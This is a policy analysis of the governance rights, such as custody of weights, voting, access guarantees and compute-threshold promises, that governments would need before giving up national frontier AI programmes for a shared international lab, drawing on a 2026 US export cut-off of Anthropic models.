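# Governance Rights Partners Would Need to Give Up a National Frontier AI Lab

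## What a shared frontier lab is and who has proposed one

A shared frontier lab is an organisation that trains frontier models for several governments, which own or direct it together. A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at the time. Private companies build nearly all such models today, most of them in the United States and the rest mainly in China. In a shared lab, governments would pool money, chips and researchers. Each might also promise not to run a national programme, meaning its own effort to train frontier models through a public body or a favoured company. The member with the most computing power, money or votes is the lead state, and the other members are its partners.

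A partner that makes this promise risks being shut out of the lab later, with no frontier model of its own and perhaps no team left that could build one. It will want rights in return, and it will want them in the founding agreement, because its bargaining power falls once it has contributed its researchers and chips to the shared lab. Which rights are worth having depends on how a model is built and who can interfere at each stage.

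### Making and running a frontier model

Training starts from a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. The developer feeds the network a passage of text or code, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each value slightly to reduce that error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network has broad abilities. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most capable systems take months to train and take up a large fraction of a company's compute (its chips, data centres and power). Whoever controls the compute decides whether a training run starts, what data goes into it and when it stops.

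The finished values, called the model weights, are stored in a file. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run and alter the model without asking the lab, and the lab cannot take the copy back. A copy of the weights is therefore the strongest guarantee a partner could ask for, and also what a thief would most want to steal.

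Before releasing a model, the developer trains it further on good answers and solved tasks, and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon. Whoever directs this stage decides what the model will and will not do for its users. Those decisions hold only while the weights stay with the lab, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further and remove the refusals. Partners will also have legitimate reasons to adapt a model, for their own languages, courts or armed forces. They can do some of this without the weights, through an interface the lab provides, but under conditions the lab sets.

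Inference is the running of a trained model to get answers or work from it. The chips are usually in a distant data centre, whose operator can read the requests and set the price. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that a foreign supplier could also copy sensitive data, hold back the best capabilities, degrade the service or end it. Losing inference also makes it harder for a country to build a replacement. AI agents already do much of the work inside a frontier lab (Leicht, 2026, *The Moonshot*), so a government that loses access to the best models has to start its own programme with inferior tools.

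### Why governments consider pooling

The case for pooling rests on a difference between two kinds of cost. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, so governments save little by sharing them. A training run costs the same whether one country uses the result or twenty do. Abecassis and colleagues expected the cost of the leading run, and of the cluster of chips that carries it out, to rise steeply (billions of dollars):

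| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

If, for example, seven governments split the cost of the 2028 cluster equally, each would pay about 3 billion dollars instead of the nearly 21 billion one would pay alone.

These projections probably understate the cost. They cover only one training run and one cluster, but a lab that wants to stay at the frontier also needs compute for experiments, for its own coding agents and for the later stages of training, which have become much more expensive since 2025. Leicht guesses that a new lab would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips over four years, and that the whole project would cost roughly 500 billion dollars. Leicht disclaims expertise in data centres and claims only that the order of magnitude is right. One rental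 price suggests that this is reasonable. By Leicht's account, the US developer Anthropic pays its competitor xAI 1.25 billion dollars a month for a single cluster, or 15 billion a year, which is more than the projected cost of building the leading cluster of 2027. Partners would still split the cost, but each share may be tens of billions of dollars rather than three billion.

Compute is also very unevenly spread. In late 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Their underlying count, for October 2025, gives the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. The count comes from a database of known AI supercomputers, so the proportions are more trustworthy than the totals. Some of the European Union's 5% may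 be American-owned. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a European Commission report in which the bloc's five largest cloud providers are all American.

The shares will have changed since then, and Europe is trying to increase its own. In July 2026 the Commission invited firms to bid for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil reports that they would more than double the EU's current computing power. Together they would hold at least 700,000 chips, under a quarter of what Leicht thinks one competitive lab needs, and many other users would have a claim on them. Timing is also a problem, because Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories delivering chips by 2027, yet the call for tenders stayed open until 12 November 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call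 open until 12 November* (2026).

Governments have become less confident that they can rely on American companies for AI models, above all since June 2026, when a US export control cut foreign users off from a leading American model. Without that concern, cost alone would not push them towards a joint lab, since most could keep buying American models. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained at a Paris summit in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Building alone looks no easier than before, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities by itself.

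### Two families of proposal

In the first family, the United States is the dominant member. The most concrete design comes from the research group Forethought, whose *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat was the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies set up in the 1960s. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would have a small majority of the votes and half of the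 data centres, while each founder would keep a piece of the encrypted weights. Belfield's earlier plan for a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' financial contributions determine how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. Compared with a private project and a purely national one, Belfield ranks such a partnership first on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one person's judgement, and the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

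In the second family of proposals, middle powers build the lab without the United States. The slogans come from two European precedents. A "CERN for AI" would follow the physics laboratory near Geneva, where states share the cost of machines that none could afford alone. An "Airbus for AI" would follow the aircraft maker, with governments carrying the early risk and ending up as part-owners of a commercial company. Abecassis and colleagues, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cite both precedents. They argue that "bridge powers" could reach the frontier by pooling compute, data and staff, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Leicht's version has a core of the EU, Canada and Australia, with places held open for Britain, Japan and South Korea. The lab would run like a private company under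 a small group of founders and buy up much of the existing industry outside the United States and China. Members that left could not take their money back. Leicht concedes that none of this will happen under current politics.

Comparing a shared frontier lab to CERN makes the idea look better than it is. Belfield objects that frontier AI, unlike particle physics, has significant military uses, which make espionage and theft of the model much more serious. A physics laboratory can publish its results and let visiting scientists come and go, but a frontier lab that did so would give away its members' main asset. The fighter programme better shows how governments behave when they share something they would also like to keep from one another.

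In a US-led lab, the main danger to partners is that the United States could take what it needs from them and carry on alone. In a lab without the United States, the partners may never reach the frontier, or the US government may draw them away one by one by offering data centres and exemptions from export controls. Such a lab would also be exposed to American power because it would depend on Nvidia's chips, and the US government can stop their export.

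The proposals are also connected. Forethought wants the smaller democracies to form a coalition first and then make an agreement with Washington as a group. Belfield calls an allied lab without the United States very much a second-best option, but thinks the possibility of one would give allies leverage when they ask to join an American lab. So a government could sensibly plan for a middle-power lab even if it hoped never to need it, if Washington found the plan believable.

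### What exists in December 2026

The closest thing to a shared lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The lab will be a non-profit with 800 million euros of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over 1 billion euros and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

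EFAI brings together several governments in a common organisation with a stated interest in frontier models, but it is still a long way from the frontier. Its private funding would cover about three weeks of the rent that Anthropic reportedly pays for its borrowed cluster, although that excludes the public supercomputers. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, an earlier account of the plans, listed research priorities such as world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves) and AI for robots, which suggests that EFAI aims more to develop new methods than to match American labs using theirs.

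EFAI is even further from binding rights. Paperjam's *IA*, an article in the Luxembourg business press, reports that the states have not yet agreed what each will contribute. At the same Paris summit, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML announced joint plans for computing capacity to power advanced models, Hürriyet Daily News reports. France has thus joined a common lab while its favoured company expands, so it has not yet had to ask what it would need in exchange for giving up a national lab.

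Project Tapestry takes a different approach to joint training by using federated training, in which many sites train one model together while each keeps its own data. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 research and open-source organisations, launched the platform in April. BharatGen, an Indian AI company, has since promised the AI Alliance that it will help lead the training work. The first result came on 1 September. According to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. This shows that partners can train together without surrendering their data. But the test did not produce a frontier model, and because the project aims at open models, it hardly needs to settle who may hold the weights. The coalition has invited governments to contribute but does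 not ask them to give anything up.

Other public schemes supply parts of a lab. The gigafactories would provide compute, but no common model or owner. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition the Commission launched in February 2026, will fund one project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body. The winning team receives a grant, and governments do not become its joint owners. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission, by contrast, want mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body. Such oversight would constrain the companies that build the models, but would not give any of the 21 countries a model to fall back on.

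Nobody, then, has a working agreement to copy. Whoever drafts the first one will have to make six choices:

1. The promise: which training runs each partner gives up, and how the other members would discover a breach.
2. Votes: how much weight each member carries, and which decisions need more than an ordinary majority or the consent of named members.
3. Custody: who holds the model weights, and how many members must act together to unlock them.
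4. Access: which models each partner may use and for what purposes, and what remedy it has if the supply stops.
5. Compute: where the data centres stand, who owns them and whose law applies there.
6. Exit: what a member takes with it when it leaves, and what it forfeits if the others expel it or it breaks the agreement.

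## Work out what would make a partner give up its own lab

A partner has to give up its lab first, and then depend on the other members to supply models, respect votes and leave its data alone for many years. This weakens the partner's bargaining power. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment it cannot recover and the other can then demand better terms.

A national programme would also be hard to restart. Leicht expects that even a well-funded coalition would need about two years to deploy a frontier model. The government would have to get much of the know-how by hiring people from American labs, and Leicht thinks this will work less well as the labs isolate their teams and give more of the work to AI agents. The government could not count on renting those agents either, since Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for frontier AI development.

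A partner that has kept its promise could then suffer in five ways:

- The lead state, or a host state, cuts it off from the models.
- The other members outvote it on something vital, such as what to train next.
- Whoever runs the data centre learns the partner's secrets from its queries.
- The partner keeps its access but gets older or weaker models than the lead state uses.
- The lab breaks up, and the partner comes away with no weights, no team and no refund.

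American allies have already been through a cut-off, though as customers of a company and not as partners in a lab.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. On 2 June it offered the model to about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations came from at least 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, the Free Press Journal reported. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access. The access was a company's offer to organisations that met its security requirements, not an agreement between governments.

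A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners.

Anthropic received the US government's order on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an "is-informed letter", a notice that places a licence requirement on one named company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use two of its models anywhere in the world. Because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

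The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability they could have got from a Chinese model.

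Some allied governments tried to regain access. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The European Commission said that such controls should not discriminate, and its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on releasing the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

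Governments also began to talk about doing without American suppliers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney discussed AI with Macron for 45 minutes on the night of the order, and two days later he told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). On 16 June French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology. The domestic intelligence agency would also replace the American software company Palantir with a French firm (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Macron wanted more access to American AI and warned in the same week that nobody would buy models that Washington could switch off overnight.

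On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, and had promised the US government early access to future models for testing. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests. International users of Mythos 5 waited longer than the American organisations, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June. In Anthropic's account, allied governments had no part in the settlement.

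Leicht thinks that the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hardly considered the effect on allies. If so, a clause in the founding agreement that forbids members to cut one another off for political advantage would not have covered the June order. The guarantee has to hold whatever the reason, or list the permitted reasons and set a procedure for invoking them. The government also gave no notice of the order and did not publish it.

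The treatment of Anthropic's foreign employees is even more worrying for a shared lab on American soil. If a third of its researchers came from partner countries, a letter like this one could lock them out of the model they were building. A second American supplier would not have been much protection either. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6 for a time.

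The episode also shows how a supplier can learn about its customers' business. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it has promised to alert the US government quickly to significant patterns of misuse. Both measures have a sensible purpose, but a foreign defence ministry using such a service leaves a month's record of its questions with an American company.

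### What a partner could do instead

A government will compare membership with its outside option, meaning the best it could do without the shared lab. A national lab at the frontier would be the most attractive, but hardly any country could pay for one. Leicht's estimate of 500 billion dollars over four years is for a coalition, and a single country would save little by going alone, since the training runs would cost the same. The estimate breaks down as follows:

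| Item | Billion dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political package | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions, dividends for people the project harms |
| Staff | 65 | 7 founders, 150 senior researchers, 3,000 technical staff, and the shares they forfeit by leaving American labs |
| Company buyouts | 25 | Roughly half of the members' existing AI developers |
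| Interim compute | 25 | Rented clusters and repurposed public supercomputers |
| Grid and power plants | 10 | Connections and some generating capacity of the project's own |
| Electricity | 3 | Running the data centres |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

The items add up to between 486 and 511 billion dollars. Some of the smaller estimates look doubtful. Leicht budgets 10 billion dollars for the senior researchers, but 150 people at the stated 5 to 8 million a year would cost less than 5 billion over four years. The electricity estimate looks too low, since running 5 gigawatts for one year costs about 2.2 billion dollars at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Neither correction changes the order of magnitude, because chips and data centres make up more than half of the total. For comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies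 to invest over 700 billion dollars in capital in 2026.

The second-largest and most unusual item is the political package. Leicht calls it effectively a set of bribes, meant to keep voters supportive while the project uses up power and money for years without producing a frontier model. A partner in a shared lab would face the same problem at home, and would have to defend spending on a lab in which other countries also had a say.

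Existing national programmes are much smaller. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 companies and organisations as investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. That is under 1% of the number Leicht thinks a frontier lab needs, although Noetra's chips are of a newer generation. The programme is aimed mainly at robotics and industry. South Korea had four new models on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026, but Brookings does not consider them equal to the best American and Chinese models.

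Leicht argues that such "fast-followers", which stay some months behind the frontier, are of little strategic use. If the United States withholds its best models, a second-best model does not make up for the loss, and it is harder to build because there is less to imitate. If the United States does not withhold them, a country can buy them. This argument leaves out temporary interruptions like the one in June, when access disappeared for 19 days. During such an interruption, a domestic model six months behind the frontier could keep a tax office or a hospital running. Leicht grants that fast-followers are useful where the frontier matters less, and that they weaken American leverage a little. Even that small effect is useful to a government negotiating its way into a shared lab.

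Most governments will keep buying access, which is cheap and gets them the best models on sale. Before the cut-off, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommended several overlapping import deals, with domestic models below the frontier as a reserve. Abstaining would be worse because, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, a state that limits its use of frontier AI to avoid dependence may fall behind economically and militarily.

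A government can try to make its access more secure with a bilateral deal, but a hosting deal would be worth little unless the US government signed it as well as the company. In a newsletter, Forethought suggests hosting data centres for American labs in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in the labs, and using so much AI that they cannot afford to lose the country's business. These measures give a lab a reason to keep serving the country. In June, however, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and the US government stopped it. Anthropic complied within hours, even with hundreds of millions of users at stake. A data centre on French soil would not have helped, since the order applied to foreign persons wherever they were.

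The competition economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, raises a more basic objection to a later proposal by Leicht, under which Europe would combine its factories and industrial data with American models and rely on mutual need to keep the terms fair. Caffarra asks who controls the combined system once a factory depends on the model, and who then keeps the profits. Caffarra argues that Europe has already lost this contest in cloud computing, that the deal would extend the same dependence to manufacturing, and that Europe should build its own technology instead.

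Caffarra is right that needing each other at signing does not protect Europe afterwards. A data centre is hard to move, which gives the host some hold over the American company, but a factory redesigned around one model is also hard to switch to another. Which side is more locked in will vary by industry. Caffarra's objection also applies to a US-led shared lab, to which partners would contribute data and staff. It is less persuasive as a case for building everything at home, since somebody would still have to find Leicht's 500 billion dollars.

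Bilateral deals may also come with a condition against joining other projects. The EU signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June, within weeks of the cut-off. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that, according to Brookings, would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could cover a middle-power lab. Nobody has established whether the department sent it.

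Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer the best protection against a cut-off. Nobody can withdraw a copy already on a government's own servers, and the government can use it without sending queries elsewhere. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that they may still create dependence. The developer can stop publishing new versions, and the government still needs chips to run the models. The best open models also now come from China, and some security services will not accept them.

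Finally, a group of governments could use its position in the chip supply chain to bargain for access. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes trying this before paying for a joint lab. Bargaining costs much less, but acting on a threat to restrict supplies may destroy the group's leverage. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026).

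How good these options are depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues reduce the question to two variables: how fast the frontier moves, and how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap ones, which they call the "frontier premium". These give four scenarios: "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World". In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models. For this scenario, they advise some middle powers to look for a place in the supply chain where cutting them off would harm the United States. They find such leverage valuable in almost every scenario.

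If the gap between downloadable models and the frontier stays small, a government has little reason to join a shared lab and even less to close its own, because it can download a model nearly as good. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a similar future, "Generic AI", in which costs fall sharply and models become as interchangeable as generic medicines. A large gap makes membership much more attractive, but it also gives the lead state more to gain by keeping the best models for itself, so partners' distrust of a US-led lab will be most justified when they are keenest to join.

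No one can be sure which of these scenarios will happen, but restricted access is already normal for the most capable models. Anthropic offers its current Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

### Why Britain, Japan and South Korea might stay out

Britain, Japan and South Korea would strengthen any lab formed without the United States. Leicht credits Britain with technical talent and a capable state, and Japan and South Korea with economic weight and important positions in the semiconductor supply chain. But Leicht doubts that any of them would reliably join, because of their relations with Washington and their need for American security guarantees.

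They also have the best chance of a separate deal with Washington. Washington might use data centres and export exemptions to tempt allies away, and Leicht thinks Britain is the most likely to qualify. Britain might join the lab and then leave for such an offer, or never join because it hopes for one. A member that leaves halfway does more damage than one that never joined, because the lab will have been designed around its contribution. Leicht would therefore start with the countries most likely to stay and admit others later, on less favourable terms.

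Later events only partly fit this picture. Britain asked Washington for special treatment in June, as Leicht would have predicted, but did not get it, so a private arrangement should now look less attractive to Britain. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica before the EU did. Leicht also warns that these judgements can quickly become outdated, since relations with the United States can sour as fast as Canada's have, and another cut-off or two might change minds.

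Leicht also suggests a lower tier of membership, in which other countries would pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights. This would suit Japan, which could keep Noetra and still use the lab's models. But if the lower tier offers too much, governments that would have joined fully may settle for it. The lab would then collect their money without getting their promise to stop building their own frontier models.

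### When joining is worth the risk

A small calculation shows how the outside option and the fear of failure work together. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a working shared lab is worth 100 to a partner, and that membership costs 10. With probability *q* the guarantees fail, and the partner, having closed its own programme, ends up at minus 50 before the cost. The expected value of joining is then:

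(1 − *q*) × 100 + *q* × (−50) − 10 = 90 − 150*q*

A partner joins if this is more than its outside option is worth. If the outside option is worth 5, joining pays as long as *q* is below 57%. If it is worth 35, perhaps because the country has a decent developer of its own and a good relationship with Washington, *q* has to be below 37%. Now suppose that the exit terms let a partner recover enough to end at 0 instead of minus 50. The value of joining becomes 90 − 100*q*, and both limits rise:

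| Outside option | Highest acceptable *q* if failure leaves the partner at −50 | Highest acceptable *q* if failure leaves it at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 85% |
| 35 | 37% | 55% |

Suppose both partners put the risk of failure at 50%. Joining is then worth 15, so the weaker partner signs and the stronger one refuses. The drafters can win over the stronger partner by using vetoes, supply guarantees or shared custody of the weights to bring the risk below 37%, or by improving the exit terms until failure leaves it at minus 10 or better. These two kinds of rights can partly replace each other, because reducing the risk of failure is worth less when failure does less damage. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points is worth 15 when failure means minus 50, but only 10 when it means 0.

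The protections a partner prefers will depend on how much it trusts the other members. A veto or a supply guarantee works only if the others respect it when doing so is against their interests. Chips on the partner's own territory, a team that stays together or a usable copy of the weights will help even if the others break their commitments. So a government that has a national developer and remembers June 2026, such as France, will probably insist on assets it controls. A small state without enough chips to run the model gets little from a copy of the weights. It would do better to ask for a supply guarantee with a real remedy, and for voting rules that let several small members block a decision together.

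A partner with a poor outside option needs protection at least as much as one with a good outside option, but the others know it will join without that protection. If each government negotiates for itself, those that could most easily stay out will get the best rights. Small partners can avoid this by negotiating as a group, or by insisting that any right one member obtains goes to every member.

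By the same calculation, the June cut-off could have made partners either more or less willing to join a US-led lab. It made bought access less valuable, which lowers the value of the outside option and makes joining more attractive. It also made American guarantees less believable, which raises *q*. If the value of the outside option fell from 35 to 20, for instance, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 37% to 47%. A partner whose estimate of the risk rose by more than those ten points would be less willing to join than before. For a lab without the United States, the full fall in the outside option makes joining more attractive, while the fear of an American cut-off matters mainly because it could affect the supply of chips.

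A negotiator should correct two simplifications in the calculation. First, it treats a 50% chance of disaster as tolerable if the average outcome is good enough, but a government responsible for national defence may refuse any deal whose worst case is too bad. Second, it gives both partners the same loss if the guarantees fail, although a country with no lab has less to dismantle. If the weaker partner's payoff on failure were minus 10 instead of minus 50, that partner would accept up to a 77% risk of failure, even without better exit terms. Countries with less to dismantle are therefore the easiest to recruit, but their promise not to build is also worth the least to the others.

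A country with a serious programme can reduce its risk by giving up the programme in stages. It might close half on signing and the rest only after the joint lab has supplied it with frontier models for two years. It would then lose much less if the arrangement broke down early. The other members would have to accept that one partner would keep half of its own lab for those two years.

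## Define what each partner promises not to build, and how that is checked

Before a government can close its programme, at once or in stages, the agreement has to define what it is closing. "No national lab" could mean any of four promises:

| The partner promises | What it may still do | An easy way round the promise |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of compute | Train smaller models, run large ones, do any research | Use better methods, or split one run into several |
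| No public money for frontier training | Let private firms train whatever they can pay for | Give a firm cheap electricity, guaranteed orders or time on a public supercomputer |
| No automated AI research | Train large models for other purposes | Describe a research agent as a coding assistant |
| No frontier training by private firms under its law | Run a government programme, unless another clause forbids it | Let the firm rent chips abroad |

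The right choice depends on what the lab is for. A lab without the United States as a member needs its members' money, chips and researchers, and a ban on public funding for rival projects would secure most of that. Forbidding a company such as Mistral to train large models would mainly help its American competitors, which the agreement would not bind.

Forethought, by contrast, wants a US-led lab to have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. A ban on public money would do little to secure that monopoly, because private companies run the American frontier labs. The promise has to bind firms, both those headquartered in a member state and those that train in data centres there. Otherwise a French developer could avoid the promise by renting chips in Norway, or an American one by training in France.

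Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the shared lab could build the general models, while national firms would instead adapt them, develop applications and work on specialised fields, much as businesses rely on public roads and power grids without building their own. Firms would keep their customers and many of their staff. But adapting a model can involve a great deal of further training, so the agreement must say whether the training counted against a firm includes the model's original run. If it does, a firm might need approval to adapt any large shared model. If it doesn't, a firm could add almost a full frontier run on top of the lab's best model and end up ahead of the lab. A separate, lower limit on extra training would avoid both problems.

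### Forethought's draft rule

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (a thousand trillion trillion calculations) only if the project approves the run. The member must also accept oversight to verify that it is not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research and development. A model with that ability could help a small team catch up with the shared lab or overtake it.

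An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the 79,000 H100 equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in the G7 outside the United States would need roughly a year to perform 10²⁷ operations. A European gigafactory with 100,000 newer chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, would need less than four months. So the limit would restrict a partner with one gigafactory, but would hardly affect a country without a large cluster.

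Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, but it can be roughly estimated from cost. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour, 10²⁷ operations cost about 1.4 billion dollars. Abecassis and colleagues consider xAI's Grok 4 the leading run of 2025 and put its cost at 480 million dollars, which would make it roughly a third of the limit. They projected that the leading run of 2026 would cost a little over 1.1 billion dollars, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of 5 to 10 billion by then. The largest runs of 2026 have therefore probably reached or passed 10²⁷ operations.

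A fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limit would change in meaning as follows:

| Years after signature | Run that would have matched 10²⁷ operations using the methods of signature day | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
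|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

After four years, the limit would have to be lower than the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that OpenAI used, by Belfield's figures, for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another advance like that could make a limit that the members review every three years out of date within months.

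The case for lowering the limit over time is less clear. Belfield expects regulatory thresholds to rise, so that they catch only a few frontier systems. A rising limit suits a lab whose members only want to stop duplicating one another's most expensive work. If they want to keep others from gaining dangerous abilities, the limit has to fall, and it will eventually cover models that ordinary companies and universities train. The members should decide which aim they have before they argue about where to set the limit.

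Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are too low for a shared lab that lets national firms continue, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The two-level structure is still useful because members would learn from reports on medium-sized runs when small models were becoming too capable.

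The limit could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the shared lab's largest run. At the threefold annual rate, a partner training at the limit would be about two years behind the lab if its methods were equally good. The formula would also prevent the other partners from suddenly lowering the limit and shutting down its remaining developers. But if the lab stagnated, the formula would hold the partners back while outsiders moved ahead.

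Forethought leaves revision of the limit to the project. Revision is not on its list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, so a simple majority would presumably be enough, and the United States would have 52%. The same applies to approving individual runs, so the United States could let an American company exceed the limit and refuse a Japanese one. Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could also block any penalty against itself. It would be better for a technical committee to propose a new limit every year, with partners' consent needed to raise or lower it, because lowering the limit closes down work that partners expected to keep and raising it mostly benefits whoever has the most chips.

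The condition on automated research applies only to runs above 10²⁷ operations, but smaller runs will eventually be able to produce the same ability. The members would also need a test for "meaningfully". A good coding model already helps AI researchers somewhat, so without a test the overseers could object to almost any strong coding model, or to none. One possible test is to measure how much the model speeds up a human team on a fixed set of research tasks.

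### How the other members would check

Checking starts with chips, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them and few companies make them. Belfield proposes a registry in which every advanced chip has a unique number and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. Reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible.

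A registry misses chips sold before it opened, smuggled chips and chips from manufacturers that do not report. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, electricity consumption and intelligence work to find the chips sold before the registry opened. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites. Allies sharing a lab have little need for such a strict limit, because a run of 10²⁷ operations on 16 chips would take about 5,000 years. They can concentrate on large sites.

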